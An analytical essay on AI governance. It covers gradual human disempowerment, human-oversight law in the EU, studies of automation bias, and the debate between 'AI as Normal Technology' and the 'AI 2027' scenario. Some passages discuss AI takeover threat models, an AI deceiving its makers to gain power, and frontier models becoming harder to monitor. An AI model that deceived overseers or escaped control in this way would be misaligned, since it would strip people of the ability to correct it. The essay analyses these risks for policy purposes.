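Even good indicators are useless if governments ignore them. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) explains how this could happen in governments that use highly capable AI to allocate resources. Visible crises already attract more attention than slow dangers, and AI systems that select news to hold people's attention make this worse ("salience capture"). Each crisis draws money and analysts away from prevention, until agencies have nobody left who could challenge an AI's advice ("capacity cascade"). Meanwhile, the AI keeps pursuing values that people specified decades earlier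 ("value lock-in").

In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting an AI's decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years but do not prevent it. These dates depend on the rates built into the simulation, so they are weak evidence of when such a decline would happen. The pessimism about safeguards is also excessive, because a society could use the ten years gained to adopt stronger measures.

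Sahoo's own measures are deliberately inefficient. Prevention agencies would have constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. Officials would have to deliberate on the most important decisions themselves, because judgement fades without practice. Regions and generations would debate their values in separate forums, and barriers such as limits on corporate political speech would stop economic power from turning into political power. Those limits would face a constitutional fight in the United States, where corporations have a legal right to political speech. The programme also requires the foresight that, on Sahoo's theory, governments are losing, so it could pass only before the decline had gone far.

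*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a follow-up paper, argues that disempowerment begins in culture, where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If so, a wealth fund or a quota of human officials might come too late, because voters would already have learned to want less say.

### Whether a slow threat favours incremental rules

The case for incremental regulation is that people have time to notice slow harm. If a company run by AI poisoned a river, residents would protest and sue, newspapers would investigate, and legislators could restrict that use of AI before other companies copied it. Because organisations adopt AI at different times, later adopters could learn from the first ones' mistakes.

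*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises a sociologist's objection to the gloomier accounts. Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's papers both describe feedback that worsens the danger, but leave out the resistance it would provoke. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers later attacked threshing machines, and Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI. A uniform worldwide decline is also unlikely, because the United States, China and the European Union govern AI differently.

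This is a good reason to doubt that people would stay passive, but a weaker reason to expect orderly reform. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and warns that fear of advanced AI could divide society into hostile camps before the technology arrives. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI may change that.

Recent American politics gives the optimists some support. According to Brookings, AI's effects on work were barely on the policy agenda until 2026, when public anxiety and an election year brought many proposals. About three-quarters of adults in the surveys it cites fear that AI will cost jobs. But people notice when they lose a job, whereas Boudreaux expects that a loss of control could feel like a convenience or a relief. Public anger may therefore produce wealth funds and retraining without addressing the transfer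 of decisions to AI.

People who want early limits argue that the ability to correct course would weaken first. Boudreaux gives three reasons why control would be hard to recover: the AIs in charge would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive. An economic model summarised by MIT supports the second reason. In the model, moderately accurate AI helps people, but very accurate AI discourages them from learning, and the community's shared knowledge can fall below a tipping point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment partly as the loss of any realistic way to restore human influence, so even a large loss of influence would not count as permanent if people kept the means to recover it.

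A simple example illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose 10% of voters now think the problem is urgent, and that share rises by five percentage points a year. A reform would need 40% support today, but that threshold rises as officials lose skills and AI companies gain political influence.

| Yearly rise in the support needed | When the reform passes |
|---|---|
| 0 points | After 6 years, with 40% support |
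| 2 points | After 10 years, with 60% support |
| 3 points | After 15 years, with 85% support |
| 4 points | Never |

In the last row, every voter is convinced after 18 years, but by then even unanimous support is not enough. A slow threat therefore favours incremental rules only if concern grows sufficiently faster than the obstacles to reform. An early measure that cut the yearly rise from four points to two would make the reform possible again.

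That measure would have to pass while few people were worried, so it would need to impose little burden or be useful for some other reason. For example, requiring tax offices and hospitals to practise working without AI would also prepare them for cyberattacks and power cuts. The argument supports strict limits now in the few places where people correct everyone else's mistakes, such as courts, elections and the armed forces. For customer service or advertising, legislators can wait and see.

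Well-aligned AI might make even those limits unnecessary. A minister with an honest and wise AI adviser could ask it whether the ministry was losing control and get a useful answer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who acted on such advice unilaterally would still lose out to competitors. Duvenaud also doubts that governments would let citizens have AIs that could organise an effective protest. These replies are more convincing where rivals are ruthless than where a few governments could agree on common rules.

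Critics also object that the paper is too generous in describing today's institutions as "fairly aligned" with what people want. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. The paper states in a footnote that it does not claim institutions are just or satisfy everyone. The objection does not defeat its main argument, because AI could make a bad situation worse.

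The objection matters more for the remedies. If ordinary citizens already have little influence, they have weaker means of correction than the paper assumes, and less time to use them. Keeping current human decision-makers in place would also preserve existing inequalities, and requiring a person to approve every decision protects the public only if that person is accountable to the public.

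## Whether human-oversight laws address gradual loss of control

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives individuals rights against automated decisions. Neither law mentions gradual disempowerment, but rules that kept officials in charge of AI could slow it. Their effect depends partly on how well people supervise machines, which researchers have studied in hospitals, welfare offices and online experiments.

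### What Article 14 and Article 22 require

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and notice when it malfunctions
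- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation"
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar

These duties have not started yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors, the package moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those for benefits and hiring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time.

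Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In the first two cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene and contest the result.

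An organisation can avoid Article 22 by having an employee take part in the decision, so regulators have had to decide how much participation is enough. In their guidance, they warn against human involvement that is only a "token gesture". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even if the lender formally makes the final decision.

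Both articles are mainly about errors and discrimination in single decisions. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the use of a particular system. Under the GDPR's preamble, organisations should minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects. A wrongly refused benefit clearly falls under both laws, but they don't cover a ministry that can no longer decide claims without AI, unless someone can show that this violated a person's rights.

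### How well people supervise algorithms

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human input to be meaningful. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make agencies feel safe in adopting flawed algorithms and shift the blame to front-line staff. Human oversight requirements have kept spreading, and Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in new American rules for government AI.

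Medical experiments since then mostly support Green's first point. In one that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experimenters invented the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong, far more than a real system would, so the results show that wrong suggestions can mislead doctors, but not how often this happens at work.

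In a 2026 study of cancers that the AI failed to flag, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service found a median of 71% when they worked alone, but only 39% with AI prompts. A separate 2026 trial tested 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training about AI. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that making overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, will protect them from it.

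Some overseers are less likely than others to follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on identification tasks. On easy tasks, the West Point group's odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower (logit coefficient −0.937, standard error 0.371). *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an even stronger protective effect of training level (odds ratio 0.09), but its simulation included only 20 trainee radiologists.

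Automation bias may also be weaker at work than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs. Many of the nine used paid online participants, who had little reason to check the AI's advice.

Field studies of officials are the best guide to what would happen in a benefits office, and their results are mixed. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether child protection workers had an algorithm's help in choosing which reports to investigate. Child injuries fell by 29% with the algorithm, and the agency put fewer Black children under surveillance. Workers who had the algorithm paid closer attention to information that complemented it.

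*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions at another child welfare agency. The caseworkers focused on extreme scores and disregarded middling ones. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave staff at public employment agencies predictions of how long people would stay unemployed, hoping the staff would do more for those at risk of long-term unemployment. The staff changed how they worked, but not in the way the researchers intended.

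These officials did not approve whatever the algorithm recommended, so Green's conclusion seems too broad to apply to trained staff who have time to think. But the studies can't show whether the officials would still use their own judgement after ten years of AI advice.

### Whether people lose their skills

Two studies of colonoscopy tested how months of using AI affect doctors' skills, and their results conflict. The first, from Poland, covered 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. Changes in the mix of patients might explain some of this fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

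The second study, from Norway, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant loss of skill. The experienced doctors detected polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The study is stronger evidence than the Polish one because it was prospective, but its confidence interval is still consistent with a fall to about 23%.

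The Norwegian trainees' results may be more relevant to gradual disempowerment. The trainees found more polyps with AI, but when they later worked without it, they did no better than before, after adjustment for differences between patients. An institution that trains a whole generation this way could run short of experts even if its current experts keep their skills.

### A caseworker with 300 cases a day

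Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that government agencies in the United States decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined. If a benefits office asked one caseworker to approve 300 AI recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the caseworker would have 90 seconds for each, even without breaks or telephone calls.

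Suppose a careful check takes ten minutes and catches 90% of wrong recommendations, while a 30-second glance catches 10%. The caseworker has time for 30 careful checks and 270 glances a day. If 5% of these 300 recommendations are wrong and the careful checks are spread at random, the caseworker catches fewer than three of the 15 errors on average.

| Arrangement | Caseworkers | Decisions with a human signature | Errors corrected, out of 15 |
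|---|---|---|---|
| 30 careful checks, chosen at random | 1 | 300 | 2.7 (18%) |
| 30 careful checks on cases the AI marks as doubtful, which include half the errors | 1 | 300 | 7.5 (50%) |
| Careful checks of every case | 7 | 300 | 13.5 (90%) |

In every row, people have formal authority, the power to change a decision, over all 300 cases. Their actual influence, or how far the outcome depends on their judgement, varies fivefold by this rough measure. The second arrangement is an easy improvement, but it lets the AI choose which files the caseworker reads, which resembles agenda control in RAND's model.

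More time might not solve the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, reports that research on whether time pressure increases automation bias is inconclusive. The evidence about effort is clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. If caseworkers can approve with one click but have to write a paragraph to refuse, they will refuse less often.

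Neither law sets a maximum caseload. The AI Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a court might decide that 90 seconds per case is too little support. But the company that designs the system has to make overseers aware of automation bias, while the office that uses it decides how many cases they handle. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this uneven division of responsibility in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

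### What the laws do about a gradual loss

Human-oversight laws keep in place a person who can refuse, and they create evidence of how systems are used. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and requires the organisations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. An auditor could use these logs to find an official who approves everything. But detecting a decline in oversight over ten years would require keeping records for much longer than the law requires.

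The laws do not limit the total share of decisions that an institution delegates to AI. Suppose a ministry makes ten kinds of decision and hands one kind to AI each year, with a trained overseer for each system. It can comply with Article 14 every year, and after ten years AI recommendations will inform all its decisions. An AI that drafts policy options for the minister would probably not count as high-risk, although it might affect more people's lives than one that assesses claims.

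The right to stop a system also becomes less useful as an institution comes to depend on that system. An overseer can safely press the stop button in the first year, when colleagues still know how to process claims by hand. Ten years later, stopping the system might leave a million people without their payments, so nobody will do it except in an emergency. Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state, but it does not require the office to be able to keep processing claims without it.

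Competition is a further problem, because careful checks in the example need seven times as many staff as a mixture of checks and glances. A law that binds every firm can stop rivals from undercutting the careful ones, but only if it sets a demanding minimum. Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate".

AI agents make individual approval even harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of oversight were meant for classifiers, which give a person one output to consider. Nobody could have individually approved every message exchanged by the agents in the Hugging Face attack. People can still set such agents' goals and review the overall results, but this gives them less say in each decision.

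### Amendments that might help

An obvious amendment would require audits of how often officials override the AI. Sánchez suggests studying override rates in medicine, but warns that they are hard to interpret, so auditors would also have to plant some deliberately bad recommendations, as in the previous section's example of a benefits office. If officials catch half of 20 planted errors, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. If they catch half of 100, it is about 10. An office with 20 caseworkers could reach 100 in a week by planting one error per person per day, provided it cancels the false decisions before they affect anyone.

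A second amendment would require regular practice without AI. If each caseworker decided 45 cases by hand on one working day in 20, the office would process about 4% fewer cases. Sánchez proposes similar checks of doctors' unassisted performance, but notes that nobody knows how often they are needed. The conflicting colonoscopy studies make this amendment harder to justify as protection for individual skills. It is better justified as a way to train new staff and to test whether the office could cope if it had to switch the AI off.

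Caps on delegation address gradual disempowerment most directly, but are the hardest to write. A cap of half of all decisions would count a reminder letter and the removal of a child from its parents as one decision each, so an agency could meet it by keeping the trivial decisions for people. Legislators would do better to list the decisions that a person must make after reading the file, such as stopping a family's entire income. They would also have to avoid banning useful advice. Grimon and Mills found a 29% fall in injuries to children when an algorithm advised child protection workers, who still made the final decisions. A rule that kept the algorithm out might have prevented that fall.

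Green proposes instead that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency and let a legislature refuse another system because the agency already relies on too many. The process would work best if the legislature saw the agency's total use of AI as well as the new proposal.

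Planted errors and practice days would be worth having even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, because they would help offices find wrongly refused claims and prepare for computer failures. Strict caps would then be much harder to justify. The EU has just delayed its existing rules to reduce the burden on business, so it is unlikely to add any of these measures soon, but the new start date gives agencies a year to try the cheaper ones.

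### Human control in the Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

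- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham warned that recursive self-improvement could happen in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. He said it "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The AI Security Institute had sent him a letter about the growing risks the day before. It found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace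 human control, calls for global action* (2026).

"Human control" in the Compact therefore means that people can direct and correct an AI system, above all one that could build its successor. This meaning is closest to the fear of a takeover, although Burnham did not describe one, and the last guardrail adds misuse. American officials used the phrase more narrowly after the Shenzhen summit, to refer to military decisions. In Article 14 it would mean that a named person can overrule a particular system. Governments with quite different fears can all endorse the same words. This helps a diplomat who needs agreement from the whole G20, but it makes the agreement weak evidence of what any of those governments expects.

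A society could gradually lose influence without breaching any of the four guardrails. For example, officials in a benefits ministry could forget how to decide a claim even if the ministry's AI follows its instructions, its supplier reports every incident, and its systems pass independent checks. The first guardrail comes closest to preventing this, because people can step in only if they know enough to recognise a mistake. Burnham also said that elected governments must shape AI's future, which could support a wider reading of the guardrails. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and the standards could include tests of whether institutions can work without AI.

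Britain's domestic measures have so far concerned security. After a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. He said the attack was probably AI-enabled. A government worried about gradual disempowerment would also ask how many claims the department's staff could decide in a month without AI.

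## The policy programme of "AI as Normal Technology"

Burnham ordered a review of cyber defences, the kind of measure that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put at the centre of AI policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. Their programme rests on the view that most of AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, after a laboratory has built it.

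### Four stages at different speeds

In their account, a new ability passes through four stages before it changes an economy.

| Stage | Example from software | Pace | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Fast | Benchmarks |
| Products | Coding agents | Slower where mistakes are costly | Trials with people at work |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps | Years | Surveys of use |
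| Institutional change | Software made to order for each team | Decades | Economic statistics |

Electricity followed this pattern. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first power station, when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

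The later stages are slower because some lessons come only from real-world use. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning put people at risk. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when used in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which cannot help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness.

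Counting users can also exaggerate adoption. A study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive.

### Power and control

People who fear an AI takeover expect more capable AI to gain more power and then escape control. Those who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent AI from gaining power, so they work on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on limiting the power AI has, however capable it becomes.

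"AI as Normal Technology" defines power as the ability to change one's environment, and points out that human power has grown through tools and knowledge while human biology has hardly changed. It treats AI as one more such tool, and therefore compares AI working alone with people who use AI. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

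"AI as Normal Technology" opposes requiring a person to approve every action. Like critics of human-oversight laws, it argues that the person would either become a rubber stamp or slow the system so much that a less careful competitor would win. It prefers audits, continuous monitoring, automatic cut-outs and least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each system only the access its task requires. These controls do not assume that the AI is well-intentioned. In a benefits office, for example, the AI could be allowed to draft decisions but not to change bank details, an automatic cut-out could halt it if refusals suddenly doubled, and staff could reverse any decision for a month.

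Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the people running an AI system will notice trouble. They call deception by AI an engineering problem, because developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to catch it lying. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor is evidence against this part of their case. The July attack on Hugging Face is less clear evidence, because OpenAI had not applied its own monitors to the test.

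Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025). Mueller argues that fear of AGI depends on three mistaken beliefs: that a machine's intelligence could be general without limit, that machines would form their own aims, and that superior intelligence would bring physical power. Mueller's objection to the third is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. The objection to the second is less reassuring than it seems, because the agents in the July attack were pursuing an aim that people had given them. Mueller wants governments to deal with particular uses of computing instead of AGI.

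### From the diagnosis to the programme

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual way of weighing a catastrophe, multiplying its probability by the harm it would do. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has comparable data on AI takeover, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They would therefore not accept the decision model used earlier for the Hugging Face case, because its result depends heavily on such a guess.

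"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. It compares the risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison favours research over restriction as long as the answer arrives in time, and MIRI argues for a halt on the grounds that it may arrive too late.

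Since the two camps are unlikely to agree, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that people can accept whatever they believe about superintelligence:

- **Reduce uncertainty.** Governments would fund research on how attackers really use AI, collect reports of failures, and protect whistleblowers and independent researchers.
- **Build resilience.** This includes early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government, but also support for the free press and fair labour markets.
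- **Defend where attacks land.** A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell marketing from fraud. Mail filters, secure browsers and trained staff work whoever wrote the message.
- **Help people adopt AI.** Governments would train workers, open up public data, clarify the law and compensate those who lose out. They could tax AI companies to fund journalism and the arts.
- **Avoid restricting access to models.** Openness and competition keep power from collecting in a few hands.

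Most of this would be useful under any of the threat models, except the last item. The essay recommends promoting open models only cautiously, with a readiness to change course. The programme does not oppose regulation in general. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that the essay's case does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs.

### Why restriction creates single points of failure

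Non-proliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this makes safety depend on a single barrier. If someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the dangerous capability spreads through a society that has put off building other defences.

Restricting who may build models also leaves fewer models in use. When thousands of products depend on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows. Only the few companies allowed to build the models would have the access needed to study their dangers closely.

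Enforcement would have to get harsher every year because the knowledge is already public and training costs are falling. Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. MIRI answers that advanced chips are the bottleneck, but better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips a dangerous training run would need.

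The May essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal at all. Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but thought that AI's unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary measures. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people before harm has appeared, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses the ordinary legislative process. They don't rule such measures out, and they concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

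### A cyberattack under two policies

Suppose a new model can find flaws in software that 1,000 hospitals use. Attackers who have such a model successfully attack 5% of the remaining unprotected hospitals each month. A resilience policy pays for AI-assisted testing, repairs and rewards for people who report flaws, and it protects 100 more hospitals a month. An access-restriction policy keeps the model from attackers for four months, until an open model can do the same. These numbers are only illustrative.

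| Policy | Attacks in the first year | Attacks in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600 | 600 |
| Restriction alone | 400 | 600 |
| Resilience alone | 275 | 0 |
| Both, with early access for defenders | 105 | 0 |
| Both, but defenders also have to wait | 260 | 15 |

Restriction alone only postpones the damage, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue. But combined with resilience, four months of restriction prevent 170 attacks, more than half of those that would otherwise occur. This supports their concession and makes testing before release look better than their general suspicion of restrictions would suggest. The benefit depends on defenders getting the model before attackers do. In the last row, defenders cannot start work until attackers do, and the total is 275 attacks, the same as with no restriction.

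Real hospitals would do worse. If 200 could never afford the repairs, they would keep suffering ten attacks a month. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, power grids and small public agencies to be in the same position without help. They also admit that American governments have been bad at this kind of slow, shared work.

The programme suits cyberattacks because a hospital can restore its systems after an attack and learn from it. Every row of the table would be unacceptable if a single success could start a pandemic or give an AI lasting control. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the steps an attacker must still complete after consulting a model to protect against biological weapons, and they rely on nobody having given the AI enough power to protect against AI takeover.

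### The "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, appeared two weeks before the essay and is its best-known rival. In the scenario, an American company automates coding and then AI research, and has a superintelligence by the end of 2027. China steals a model and races to catch up, so American officials are reluctant to slow down even when they see signs that the AI is deceiving its makers. The reader can choose between two endings. In one, the AI gains the trust of governments, directs a vast build-up of robots and kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time, and a small group controls an obedient superintelligence.

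The scenario challenges the four stages at their weakest point. An AI that takes over its developer's research does not have to wait for hospitals and courts to adopt it, because only the AI company must adopt it, and the company is eager to. Later in the scenario, fear of China gives the government a reason to waive the rules that normally slow things down.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the system and a better design cannot remove them. A new medicine, for instance, still needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. The argument is persuasive about AI's benefits, but a hostile AI, like a human attacker, could skip such steps.

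A formula known as Amdahl's law shows what the two groups disagree about. If AI can do a share s of research 100 times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/100)

| Share of research that AI can do | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some of the work, such as judgement or gathering real-world data, to stay slow for a long time, while Kokotajlo and colleagues expect AI to eventually speed up all of it. The table also shows that years of moderate acceleration cannot show which view is right, because most of the speed-up comes with the last tenth of the work.

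### What the two groups agree on

Authors from both sides took part in discussions organised by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, and in November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including learning and adapting, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups think AI will behave as a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all.

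Both groups regard alignment as unsolved and would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would keep today's AI from controlling critical systems, require developers to be open about safety, have independent auditors examine models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company hides an AI's rapid self-improvement from the public.

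This list overlaps with what California, New York and Illinois have enacted, so a legislator could support those laws without choosing between the two scenarios. The two sides disagree on policies that make sense in only one scenario. *AI 2027* expects other controls to fail against strong AGI, so if strong AGI is near, its makers need reliable alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would still depend mainly on those other controls.

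Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had also become less certain about their dates. Between the scenario's publication and the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median estimate for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033.

### The thesis against the evidence of 2026

Methods advanced very fast in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in advance that no breakthrough should make anyone doubt their framework, because it concerns what happens after a breakthrough. Their position is consistent, but it means that advances in methods, the first stage in their framework, can hardly ever count as evidence against it.

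The results count against some narrower claims. Both groups had expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core of a landmark algorithm without human input. In his July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan described AI as nowhere close to the great leaps of human invention, with a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Those exceptions have since multiplied, but he can still argue that mathematics is unusual, because a computer can check a proof and nothing similar can check a business plan or a diagnosis.

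Software offers evidence about how much AI can speed up product development. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI does that third ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.4 times as fast. Moving an existing program to another programming language is an exception because the old version already defines what the new one should do. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes how one engineer supervised AI agents that moved about 535,000 lines of code to another language in 11 days.

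According to the keynote, agents' accuracy also rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy is useful if it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, but much less useful if it might fail at any task. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his view. The reliability figures suggest that nobody had built one by mid-2026.

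AI's role in AI research is the most serious challenge, and the two authors have tested it themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data, answered criticism by adding caveats, and left more than half of their budget for AI services unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were judging AI-written work.

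Later evidence weakens the claim that AI agents lack judgement about experiments. In October, *TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on eight research tasks. Efficiency can be compared only when results are measurable, so this does not show that AI can choose a question worth asking. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before also challenges "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In the July keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some such break occurs.

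AI laboratories have also adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electricity in the last century. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending does not measure results, and these researchers work for the company that makes the agents. Even so, the chart is a reason not to apply the economy's average pace of adoption to the one industry where a takeover would probably begin.

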